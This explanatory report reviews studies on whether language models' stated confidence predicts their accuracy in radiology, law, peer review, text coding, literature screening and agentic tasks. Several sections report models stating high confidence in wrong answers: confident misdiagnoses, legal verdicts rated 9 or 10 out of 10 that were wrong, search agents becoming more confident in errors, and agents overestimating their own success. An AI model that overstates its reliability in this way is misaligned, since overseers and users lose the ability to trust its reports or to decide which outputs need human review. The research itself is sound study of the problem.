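$$c\,p-c\,(1-p)=c\,(2p-1)$$

When *p* is above one half, the expected score rises with stated confidence, so the best choice is 4. When *p* is below one half, the best choice is 0 or "I don't know". A radiologist who is 75% sure and honestly says 2 can expect 2.5 points, but would expect 5 points for saying 4. The rule therefore tests whether a model can identify which of its answers are more likely right than wrong. That 50% threshold is low for a diagnosis, where a hospital might want to be 95% sure before it skips the expert's check.

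The total score also mixes accuracy with caution. A model that answers all 200 cases at full confidence, with 138 right and 62 wrong, scores 760. A model that answers only 100 cases at full confidence, with 88 right and 12 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the rest gets the same score. RadLE has a separate index for how well a model refers uncertain cases to a specialist, and a different model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, came first on it.

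The other results show that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well than the radiologists' did. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored at least 230 points lower when the score included confidence. Most of that gap must come from the confidence it gave to its answers. The research group also says that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Under this scoring rule, declining improves a score only when the answers it replaces are wrong more often than right. The problem was worst among open-weight models and those trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case.

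Human experts are also an imperfect standard on hard images. The radiologists earned less than half of the available points. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (ynet, 2026), an Israeli news report, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital in which professionals were right on about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident.

### An underconfident model that knew its weak cases

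*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for stated confidence in this group of studies. The study tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 between February and June 2026 on 200 patients with one of four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. The reference standard combined the clinical findings with a biopsy and a laboratory test for antibodies in the tissue. The models received a photograph, the patient's history and a description of the symptoms, but not the biopsy or antibody results. They divided 100% among the four diseases and rated their confidence as low (0 to 49%), moderate (50 to 79%) or high (80 to 100%).

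| Stated confidence | Claude: cases | Claude: accuracy (95% interval) | Gemini: cases | Gemini: accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 88 | 100% (95.8% to 100%) | 128 | 93.8% (88.2% to 96.8%) |
| Moderate | 94 | 97.9% (92.6% to 99.4%) | 72 | 72.2% (61.0% to 81.2%) |
| Low | 18 | 22.2% (9.0% to 45.2%) | 0 | – |

Claude made 16 errors, and 14 of them were among its 18 low-confidence answers. If a specialist had checked only those 18 patients, the remaining 182 diagnoses would have been 98.9% accurate. Gemini made 28 errors, and 20 of them were in its moderate-confidence band. A specialist would have had to check 72 patients to find those 20, and 8 errors would have remained among the high-confidence answers. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, calculated from the three confidence bands, is 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini.

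ECE ranks the two models in the opposite order. It was 0.251 for Claude and 0.083 for Gemini, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Claude's calibration error was mostly underconfidence, since it was right on 98% of the cases it rated between 50% and 79%. None of its high-confidence answers was wrong, yet its ECE was two and a half times the 0.10 that Boie and colleagues warn about. This example shows how little ECE reveals about confident errors.

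Claude had a slightly better Brier score than Gemini for the leading diagnosis (0.104 against 0.109, where lower is better), but the difference could easily be chance. The score combines accuracy, ranking and calibration, and Claude's strength in the first two roughly offset its poor calibration. Claude would have scored better, at 0.074, if it had stated its overall accuracy of 92% on every case. Gemini would have scored 0.120 by stating its own overall accuracy on every case, so its actual percentages were slightly better than a constant.

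Gemini had the lower ECE, but its confidence was less useful to a hospital than Claude's, which recalibration would greatly improve. If each band's confidence were replaced by the accuracy observed in it, Claude's Brier score would fall to about 0.025, while Gemini's would stay at about 0.110. The difference is very large, although these figures are optimistic because they use the same 200 patients to fit the correction and to test it.

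The test was easier than clinical practice because every patient had one of the four listed diseases, and the researchers had excluded anyone with an uncertain diagnosis. Mouth sores have many other causes, and a model that must divide 100% among four wrong diagnoses cannot indicate that all four are unlikely. The mix of patients was also artificial. The paper describes the cases as consecutive, but consecutive patients would be very unlikely to include exactly 50 with each disease.

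### Answers written for patients

Unlike a diagnosis, an explanation can be accurate in most respects and misleading in one. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered each question twice, once with and once without details such as the patient's age and sex, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked all 12,000 answers.

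| Model | Faulty answers overall | Faulty among answers with confidence of 8 or more | Most common confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 16.1% | 9 (84% of answers) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2% | 5.9% | 9 (71%) |
| Grok 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 10 (69%) |

Keeping only the answers with a confidence of 8 or more would have left the error rate almost unchanged, because nearly all answers were in that range. The correlation between confidence and the quality mark was at most 0.124. Shin and colleagues conclude that the confidence scores are not a reliable guide to accuracy.

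Possible errors in the marking make this conclusion less certain. Radiologists reviewed a random sample of 1,200 answers, and the final panel accepted 102 that the marking model had called ambiguous. The marking model marked about 9% of all answers as faulty, or roughly 110 in a sample of that size. The radiologists may therefore have found most of the "faulty" answers acceptable. If so, even a model whose confidence predicted its real errors very well would have shown a weak correlation, because there were few real errors to predict.

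The serious errors are more informative, though the same marking model identified them. Across the three models, 129 of the 146 answers with clinically significant misinformation had a confidence of 8 or more. Claude did better than the others, with 16 of its 26 serious errors in that range. The study's percentages imply that only about 3% of Claude's answers had a confidence below 8, yet these contained the other 10 serious errors. Checking them would have taken little work and caught more than a third of Claude's serious errors, but missed the rest. Claude's confidence could therefore help a clinic find some errors, but could not justify sending its high-confidence answers to patients unread.

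The type of question predicted answer quality at least as well as the model's stated confidence did. About 98% of answers explaining a medical term were fully accurate, compared with 82% of answers about how certain the radiologist's diagnosis was. A clinic could send all questions about diagnostic certainty to a radiologist without asking the model how confident it is.

### Why the results differ

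**Model age explains part of the pattern.** The fracture study and the exam study by Omar and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and both found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Within the exam study, the difference averaged 3.1 points for the six most accurate models and 0.1 points for the other six. But confidence doesn't always predict accuracy well in recent models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 were tested on the same patients with the same prompt in the same months, and their AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.71. Several models in RadLE 2.0 were among the newest available in mid-2026 and still made many confident misdiagnoses.

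Whether a model can get relevant evidence from its input seems to matter more than whether that input includes images. Confidence failed to predict accuracy on the text-only exam questions, but it did predict accuracy for Claude on cases that included photographs. The fracture models had only an X-ray they could barely read, so they had little basis for stating higher confidence about one wrist than another. They could still have stated 50% throughout, which would have described their ability accurately. In the mouth-disease study, the history and symptoms may have supplied much of the evidence. Abou-Bakr and colleagues did not test the models without the photographs, so it is unclear how much the images contributed.

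**Difficulty weakens the link between confidence and accuracy most when the model can't recognise it.** Twelve of Claude's 16 errors in the mouth-disease study came from mistaking linear IgA disease for mucous membrane pemphigoid. Claude had low confidence in all but two of its 16 errors, and so in at least ten of these twelve. Specialists know that the two conditions look alike, and a model could have learned that from medical texts. A model can't learn in the same way that a particular X-ray is hard to read. Most of the fractures in the wrist study were slight buckles in the bone, which are easy to miss because the image looks normal.

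**The confidence format mainly affects how high a model's stated confidence is.** Dividing 100% among several diagnoses makes a model consider the alternatives, which may explain why Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident. GPT-4o was also underconfident, by 11 points, when Omar and colleagues used the same format. However, GPT-4 was overconfident by 18 points in that study, so the format doesn't affect every model in the same way. The format also didn't produce confidence values that ranked correct answers well above wrong ones. When a model gives 84% of its answers a 9 on a ten-point scale, the scores can do even less to rank them.

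These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in several ways at once. An experiment that gave Claude Opus 4.7 the wrist X-rays and GPT-4o the mouth-disease cases, with the same confidence format for both, would show how much depends on the model and how much on the task. Until someone runs it, a hospital can't assume that the model that stated lower confidence when it was wrong about blistering diseases would do the same with brain scans.

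## Legal analysis, peer review and text coding

Lawyers, journal editors and social scientists use language models to judge whether a precedent supports an argument, how good a paper is, or what a message is about. These judgements seldom have a test that can settle disputes, as a biopsy can for many disputes in medicine. The reference standard is usually another professional's opinion, so it is often unclear what it would mean for a stated confidence of 90% to be right.

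### Legal research

A court filing can mislead by citing a real authority for a point it does not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) quotes a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026, 933 of which included this error.

Demir tested for this kind of error with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case and states its holding, meaning what the earlier court decided. The test hides that statement, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 31% of the items by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

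In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On the items with no correct holding, the model picked a holding 60% of the time, and its confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Its ECE was 0.29. Two "decision models" had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items. These are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

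GPT-6 Luna's confidence probably fell little, if at all, when the right holding was missing. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the expected calibration error. The model got 62% of the items right in Demir's main study, which asked only for an answer. If its accuracy in the pilot was similar, its average confidence over all answers was at most about 91%, the same as its confidence on the wrong picks. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence reduced the wrong picks, but any rule that rejects more answers would do that.

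One possible explanation is that the model rated how much better its choice was than the other options, rather than how likely it was to be right. The pilot can't test this explanation, and it covered only one inexpensive model with one prompt. In the main study, the share of wrong picks ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, so how confidence relates to accuracy may also vary considerably between models.

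In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law in early 2026. They used the ordinary consumer apps, as a student or an advocate would, and asked for a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Their "high-confidence error rate" is the number of wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or more, divided by 60.

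| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

A user can learn from this rate how often to expect a confident error, but it does not measure calibration, as John and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring calibration would require dividing the confident errors by the number of confident answers, not by all 60. A perfectly calibrated system that gives every verdict a confidence of 9 out of 10 would have a rate of 10%, which is worse than ChatGPT's, and a system that never goes above 8 would have a rate of zero even if all its verdicts were wrong.

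The study's averages allow a rough estimate of the missing figure, the share of confident verdicts (those scored 9 or 10) that were wrong. ChatGPT's mean confidence was 9.4 and Meta AI's was 9.1. If those means cover all 60 verdicts and the scores were whole numbers, ChatGPT must have given at least 41 confident verdicts and Meta AI at least 32. On those assumptions, between 7% and 10% of ChatGPT's confident verdicts were wrong, and between 32% and 59% of Meta AI's. A "9 out of 10" from ChatGPT was roughly accurate on this test, but one from Meta AI was badly overconfident. Checking every verdict below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors and none of Meta AI's.

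Some of the questions had no settled answer. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ruled that a 2018 amendment on enforcing contracts did not apply to older contracts, and in 2024 it recalled that ruling. John and colleagues expected a reliable system to point out that the law was uncertain. Meta AI's answer presented it as settled, with a confidence of 10. But the researchers had instructed every chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a "definitive verdict", which discourages the caution they were testing for. They accept that this may have raised the stated confidence. A lawyer who wants to know whether the law is settled should ask that separately.

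### Model-written peer reviews

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) drew on about 28,000 papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes peer reviews. Nine open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, read the papers, scored them from 1 to 10 and stated their confidence. The study treated a model's score as acceptable if it was within one point of the median score from the paper's human reviewers, because human reviewers typically differ by 1 to 1.5 points.

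The models' scores were not visibly closer to the human scores when their confidence was higher. When the models read the full text, nearly all their confidence values were between 0.7 and 1.0, whether a score matched the human median or was eight points above it. Akella and colleagues plot these results but do not report accuracy for each confidence band, so a weak relationship within that narrow range is still possible. Confidence was no more closely related to accuracy in the four models that reason at length before answering than in the other five.

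Seeing a paper's full text made the models more confident but not much more accurate. When they saw only the title, keywords and abstract, their confidence ranged more widely, from about 0.5 to 1.0. Of the five models that reviewed papers both ways, four came slightly closer to the human scores with the full text, by at most 0.4 points on average, and Llama 3.3 70B moved half a point further away.

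The models' average scores for full papers were between 7.6 and 9.0, so they came within about a point of the human median on papers that reviewers rated 7 or higher but were 4.5 to 6.2 points off on papers rated 3 or lower. Their stated confidence would have been useful only if it had dropped on weak papers, but a model that detected a paper's weaknesses would presumably have lowered the score as well. An editor could learn more from knowing that a model rarely gives low scores than from its stated confidence.

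Akella and colleagues report that human reviewers used much more of the confidence scale than the models did. They did not test whether confident human reviewers agree with the other reviewers more than hesitant ones do, so the data show only that people's confidence varies more.

The human median is also a debatable standard. Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated at 0.21 with the number of citations a paper received over five years, compared with 0.14 for the human scores. Both correlations are weak, citations measure attention as much as quality, and a model may have learned from its training data which older papers became well known. Still, someone who cared about later influence would not count some of the models' departures from the human median as errors.

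### Text coding and disagreement between coders

Text coding means labelling interviews, survey answers or messages with categories from a fixed list, called a codebook. Researchers usually judge a model's coding by how often it matches trained people's coding. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed results by confidence band and test whether matching people is the right goal.

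Three trained human coders and five models labelled 2,560 messages that school educators had sent to an AI teaching platform. They used a codebook of 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have several codes and had about two on average. Some codes are obvious from a message's wording, but others require the coder to infer what the teacher is trying to achieve.

Over all five models, human coders had assigned the same code in 29% of cases where the model's confidence was below 0.7, and in 66% of cases where it was 0.9 or higher. The individual models differed a great deal:

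- **Claude Opus 4.8:** agreement rose steadily, from 17% in the lowest band to 83% at 0.9 or above.
- **GPT-4o:** agreement rose from 27% to 64%, but the model never stated a confidence above 0.9.
- **Gemini 3.5 Flash:** agreement was nearly flat between 0.5 and 0.9 and clearly higher only above 0.9. Fewer than 9% of its codes had a confidence below 0.7.
- **GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5:** agreement was 37 and 43 points higher at high confidence than at low confidence, though Haiku's pattern was irregular at the low end.

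A single confidence cut-off would therefore work badly across these models. If a research team accepted only codes above 0.9, it would have to check every code from GPT-4o. At a cut-off of 0.7, it would accept over 90% of Gemini's codes, with little reason to trust those at 0.75 more than those at 0.55.

Codes with a stated confidence of at least 90% matched the human coding only 66% of the time, so the stated confidence was too high as a prediction of agreement. But the human coders did not agree especially well with one another either. For each message, Liu and colleagues divided the number of codes that two coders shared by the number that at least one of them had used. This overlap averaged 0.52 on the about 285 messages that all three people coded. For two coders who use equally many codes, that corresponds to sharing roughly two thirds of them.

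A model's high-confidence codes therefore matched a human coder's about as often as a second human coder's would have, and Claude Opus 4.8's matched more often. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it includes only their high-confidence codes but all the human coders' codes. Across all codes, the overlap between a model and a human coder averaged 0.30.

High confidence may mostly identify the cases on which people agree anyway. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked GPT-5 which of two short stories was closer to a third and how confident it was, from 1 to 5. Two people judged the same 100 sets of stories, and the model agreed with them 81% of the time. Agreement was 92.8% on the 69 sets where its confidence was 5, which implies about 55% on the other 31, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

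When the model and the human annotator both gave a confidence of 5, they agreed 97% of the time. This isn't a professional task, and 100 sets is a small sample, but the result shows how accepting only high-confidence answers can fill a dataset with easy cases. A researcher who then reports that the coding is 93% accurate should add that the figure applies only to those cases.

### Agreement with coders is not the same as being right

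Liu and colleagues also asked an education researcher with teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, to compare pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each set. In the 515 human-model comparisons where the expert had a clear preference, she or he chose the human coding 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), a difference that could easily be chance. Taken alone, the overlap figures of 0.52 and 0.30 would make the models look much worse than the people.

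The split was even overall but differed widely between codes. The human coders agreed fairly well on when to apply the code for English language skills, but the expert seems to have thought they used it too rarely. In disputed cases, the expert supported 61% of the models' uses of that code and 30% of the human coders' uses. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the expert supported 86% of the human coders' uses and 27% of the models'. These percentages are rough because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

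This makes the confidence results harder to interpret. They show that a high-confidence code is more likely to match a human coder, and a human coder can be wrong. Suppose that every code on which a model and a coder agree is correct, and that the model is also right in half of the cases where they disagree. Accuracy is then

$$0.29+0.5\times 0.71\approx 0.65$$

when confidence is below 0.7, and

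$$0.66+0.5\times 0.34=0.83$$

when it is 0.9 or higher. The gap between the bands falls from 37 points to about 18. It would shrink further if the models' low-confidence codes were often good ones that cautious human coders had left out. It would grow if the human coders were usually right about the low-confidence codes and the models were usually right about the high-confidence ones.

The published results don't show which of these is closest to the truth, because Liu and colleagues do not break down the expert's preferences by the models' confidence. The assumption that shared codes are correct is also doubtful, since models and people agreed moderately well on some codes where the expert endorsed neither. Confidence probably still helps predict correctness, because an expert would probably not reject most of the codes that both Claude Opus 4.8 and a trained coder had assigned. But 83%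 agreement doesn't justify telling a client that 83% of those codes are right.

Informative confidence and good coding do not always go together. The expert preferred Gemini 3.5 Flash's codes to the human ones in 58% of clear comparisons, although the model's confidence was nearly useless below 0.9. The expert preferred GPT-4o's codes in 40%, but that model's confidence tracked agreement quite well within the range it used. Claude Opus 4.8 did well on both measures, and the expert preferred its codes in 59%. A team that chose a model only because its confidence tracked agreement could end up with worse coding.

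The expert's opinion is also an imperfect standard. It came from one person, and Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the coders. Judging accuracy by this expert's preferences therefore has the same problem as judging it by the coders' decisions.

Asking the model to predict something that a team can check is more practical. For text coding, this could be the chance that a second trained coder would assign the same code. The team can see whether the codes match even if the two coders never agree on who is right, so it can measure calibration in the usual way. A law firm could ask for the chance that a senior partner would accept a citation, and have the partner judge a sample from every confidence band without seeing the model's stated confidence. A stated confidence of 80% would then have a clear meaning, though a limited one, because any errors the partner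 missed would count as correct answers.

### Relevance ratings in literature screening

Researchers who write a systematic review search for every study on a question, then read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which ones to examine in full. Models can help with this screening, but studies use the word "confidence" for two different numbers. One is a relevance rating, where 0 means that a record clearly doesn't belong in the review and 100 means that it clearly does. The other is confidence in the decision, whatever the decision is. If a relevance rating is a true probability, the two are related like this:

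| Relevance rating | Decision | Confidence in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Include | 95% |
| 55 | Include | 55% |
| 5 | Exclude | 95% |

Confusing relevance ratings with confidence scores can ruin a deferral rule. Suppose a team sends every record with a score below 80 to a person. If the scores are relevance ratings, the person gets all the records the model was most confident about excluding. Since reviews usually exclude more than 95% of records at this stage, the person would have to check nearly every record. The same confusion occurred with wrist X-rays, where GPT-4o gave low numbers to its "no" answers.

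In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B rate the records of three published reviews from 0 to 100 for "inclusion confidence". The human reviewers, after reading the abstracts, had kept at most 26% of the records rated 75 or higher. Read as probabilities of relevance, these ratings were therefore far too high.

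Much of this is because relevant records are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are relevant, and a model rates 90 of them at 75 or higher, along with 5% of the rest. It then passes 90 relevant records and 495 irrelevant ones, so only 15% are relevant. The model is still useful, because a person now has to read 585 abstracts instead of 10,000. In the review on vitamins and COVID-19, the three models kept 74% to 92% of the relevant records at this cut-off and excluded more than 90% of the irrelevant ones.

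The best cut-off for the ratings differed between reviews. In a review on antibiotic resistance with 21,116 records, Llama 3.1 8B gave ratings of 75 or more to about 87% of the irrelevant records. Cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 all gave practically the same result, and the best cut-off was 97. For the COVID-19 review, the best cut-off for the same model was 55. A team can find the best cut-off for its own review only by screening some records by hand first.

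Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout label each of 1,888 records "relevant" or "not relevant" and then give their confidence in that decision from 0 to 100%. People then checked every record with a confidence below 80% and every record on which the two models disagreed.

This is a sensible use of stated confidence, but the study doesn't show whether it worked. On 150 records that people had also labelled, Llama 3.3 was right 78% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 84%. Llama 3.3 missed 26 of the 80 relevant papers, and Llama 4 Scout missed 16. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those misses had a confidence below 80%, so we can't tell how many the rule would have sent to a person. That is the most important figure for screening, because no person will check a relevant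 paper that a model excludes with high confidence. The sample may also differ from the full set of records, since just over half of it was relevant, while the whole screening process passed only 21% of records.

A rating of how much two things differ can also look like confidence. Thennal and Hatzel's prompt for GPT-5 defined a confidence of 1 as two stories being too similar to tell apart, and 5 as the winning story being clearly closer. The scores predicted agreement well, presumably because large differences are easier to judge, but a model could report a large difference and still choose the wrong story.

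### Occupational codes, tariff codes and incident reports

Few studies of other kinds of professional classification seem to report results by confidence band. Much of this work would suit deferral well, though, because it has a fixed list of categories and a large backlog.

In customs classification, for example, importers must give each product a tariff code, and a wrong code can delay a shipment or change the duty. *ATLAS* (2025) tested models on 200 US customs rulings. It reports how often all ten digits of a code were right, how often the first six were, and how many digits were right on average, but nothing about confidence. Its best model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, got all ten digits right 40% of the time, so a confidence score would be useful to importers if it showed which codes were likely to be correct.

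*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) trained small models on 23,355 cargo descriptions from the port of Busan. These models choose each digit by its token probability and never state a confidence. The port terminal did not have the true codes, so the researchers used codes generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference standard. A confidence score tested on this data could therefore be shown to predict only whether a model's code matched Gemini's, not whether it was correct.

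Occupational coding turns job descriptions such as "factory chief" into standard codes, which health researchers use to study hazards at work. Older coding software learns from jobs that experts have already coded, and it usually gives a confidence score. Some teams automatically accept every code that scores above 95%, which reduces manual work by an estimated 20% to 56%. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, built around the language model Qwen3-14B, that gives no confidence score. Langezaal and colleagues designed the tool to work without a set of expert-coded examples, and they expected stated confidence to be poorly calibrated without such a set to correct it. They leave confidence scores to future work.

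The experts would also be an unreliable standard here. On 36,062 job descriptions from a study in East Asia, the tool chose the same detailed code as the experts 42.6% of the time, while different coding centres agreed with each other 51% to 56% of the time. Some disagreements came from missing information. For example, the code for a company director depends on the company's size, which the descriptions rarely mention and human coders may have looked up.

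Whether an answer counts as right also depends on its purpose. Langezaal and colleagues used the tool's codes and the experts' codes to look up whether each worker had been exposed to 12 hazards, such as dust, pesticides and solvents. The two sets of codes gave the same result in 90% to 99% of cases. Many neighbouring occupations carry the same risks, and most jobs involve no exposure to a given hazard. A stated confidence of 90% would therefore have been much too high for the occupational code but about right for the exposure. But among workers whom the experts' codes marked as exposed, who are the focus of the research, agreement was as low as 73% for some solvents, so 90% would have been too high for them.

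Incident reports, such as those on medication errors or workplace accidents, raise similar problems because severe incidents are rare and staff often disagree about causes. A hospital that wants a model to sort its reports would need at least two people to classify a sample of them, and would need to check the model's confidence separately on the severe incidents.

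## Agents that search, use tools and work in steps

An agent's final confidence should account for possible errors at every step it took. If the hospital's agent labels a lesion's growth "suspicious" with 90% confidence, the label can be wrong because the agent fetched the wrong earlier scan, because its program measured the wrong area, or because the agent misread a correct measurement. An agent that considers only the chance of misreading the measurement will be overconfident.

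An error in one step also carries into later steps. If the agent fetches another patient's scan, the program will measure the difference between two people's brains, and every later result will be wrong even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

Tools can add errors that the model may be unable to detect. For example, a legal agent whose database ends in 2023 would find the Indian Supreme Court's ruling on older contracts but not the court's later decision to recall it. The agent could reason well from that ruling and still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

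### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated trajectory

It is tempting to calculate the confidence for a whole trajectory by multiplying the confidence of its steps. Suppose the agent fetches the right scan for 80 of 100 patients and measures the lesion correctly for 80 of 100, and that it states 80% confidence in each step. Both steps are perfectly calibrated, and multiplying them gives 64%. How many patients get a correct result depends on where the errors fall:

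| Where the errors fall | Patients with both steps right | Product of the two confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps fail for the same 20 patients | 80% | 64% |
| Errors in the two steps are unrelated | 64% | 64% |
| The two steps fail for different patients | 60% | 64% |

The product is right only in the middle row. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies of the two steps and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the chance that both are right is

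$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Lin and colleagues give this formula along with a more extreme example, in which each of two steps succeeds half the time. The product is 25%, but the true success rate is 50% if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

When one error makes later ones more likely, errors cluster in the same runs, so multiplying the true accuracies of the steps underestimates the share of runs with no errors. Lin and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. They counted a step as right unless it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would contain no wrong step, but 62% did. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

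However, a user can multiply only the stated confidences, and any overconfidence in them compounds. In a separate experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, the individual steps had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20. Using the product of their stated confidences as the confidence for the whole chain gave an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53. Where Lin and colleagues could separate the causes, compounded overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as correlated errors.

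The multiplication also assumes that one wrong step ruins the result, but agents can often repair their mistakes. In the household tasks, the agent recovered in about 60% of the runs that contained an error. Only 10% of those runs succeeded, mainly because the repair took too many of the 50 steps allowed. When the agent made its first error, its average confidence in that action was 86%.

Asking the agent for the chance that the whole task will succeed avoids multiplying its confidence across steps, but this forecast needs to be tested separately. Over the last ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in individual steps was 31 points too low while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high, so testing only the steps would have made the agent seem too cautious.

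### Search and code have different effects

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of how tools change a model's confidence, then develops a method for training agents to state their confidence better. The pilot tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in three set-ups: answering from memory, using a tool that the prompt explained, and using the same tool after extra training with it. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The researchers compared the model's average confidence across the set-ups on only the questions it got wrong in all three.

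| Average confidence on wrong answers (overall accuracy in brackets) | From memory | Tool, prompt only | Tool, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with search | 87.9% (15.5%) | 90.1% (34.3%) | 94.8% (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA, with search | 85.9% (18.7%) | 91.1% (22.4%) | 96.7% (27.4%) |
| MATH-500, with code | 97.1% (63.4%) | 91.3% (48.6%) | 89.0% (77.0%) |
| AIME 2024, with code | 96.8% (12.2%) | 91.5% (4.4%) | 86.8% (18.2%) |

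Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. The largest changes came from the tool and the extra training together. On Natural Questions, for example, confidence in wrong answers rose from 87.9% to 94.8%, and search alone accounted for about a third of that rise. On MATH-500, code alone accounted for most of the fall in confidence.

Xuan and colleagues explain the difference by the feedback that each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for whatever answer the model was already likely to give. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't confirm it, because it used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject matter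 could account for part of the difference.

They also conclude that search makes calibration worse, but higher confidence on wrong answers isn't enough to show this. On Natural Questions, search and training raised accuracy by 28 points and produced an agent with an ECE of 0.53. The model answering from memory was right only 15.5% of the time and stated about 88% confidence when it was wrong. If those wrong answers were typical, it must have been overconfident by nearly 60 points, even if it had stated zero confidence in every right answer. Overall calibration therefore probably improved with search. But someone who checks only low-confidence answers would be more likely to miss the errors that remained, because the model stated higher confidence in them.

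Using code didn't make the model's confidence reliable either. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. The trained code agent had an ECE of 0.15 on MATH-500 and 0.69 on the harder AIME problems.

Results from a 3-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the agents that organisations use in late 2026. But much stronger models can also be overconfident after searching, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on questions that required it to find evidence.

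When an agent is asked for its confidence also matters. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small search agents for their confidence after the last search and again after the answer. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on eight sets of factual questions. In all four, confidence given after the last search had the lower average ECE, although confidence given after the answer ranked answers slightly better in some versions.

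The model's final stated confidence also seems to partly repeat the confidence it stated earlier. Xu, Liang and colleagues replaced the model's activations on wrong answers with average activations from right ones, and measured how the final confidence changed. Replacing them where the model had stated its earlier confidence had up to five times as much effect as replacing them at the end of the answer. A hospital that asks its agent for confidence at every step should therefore test the final confidence with those requests included, since they may change it.

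### Estimates before, during and after a task

Software tasks are popular for testing agents because automatic tests can check whether the result works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for three models that were then among the best. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real software, which required changing an average of 107 lines across four files.

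The estimates of success came from a separate agent built on the same model, not from the agent that did the work. This separate agent could read the files but not run the tests. It made one estimate before the work began, three during it, and one after seeing the finished change. Another version of the final reviewer was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Average estimated chance of success (AUROC in brackets) | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
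|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

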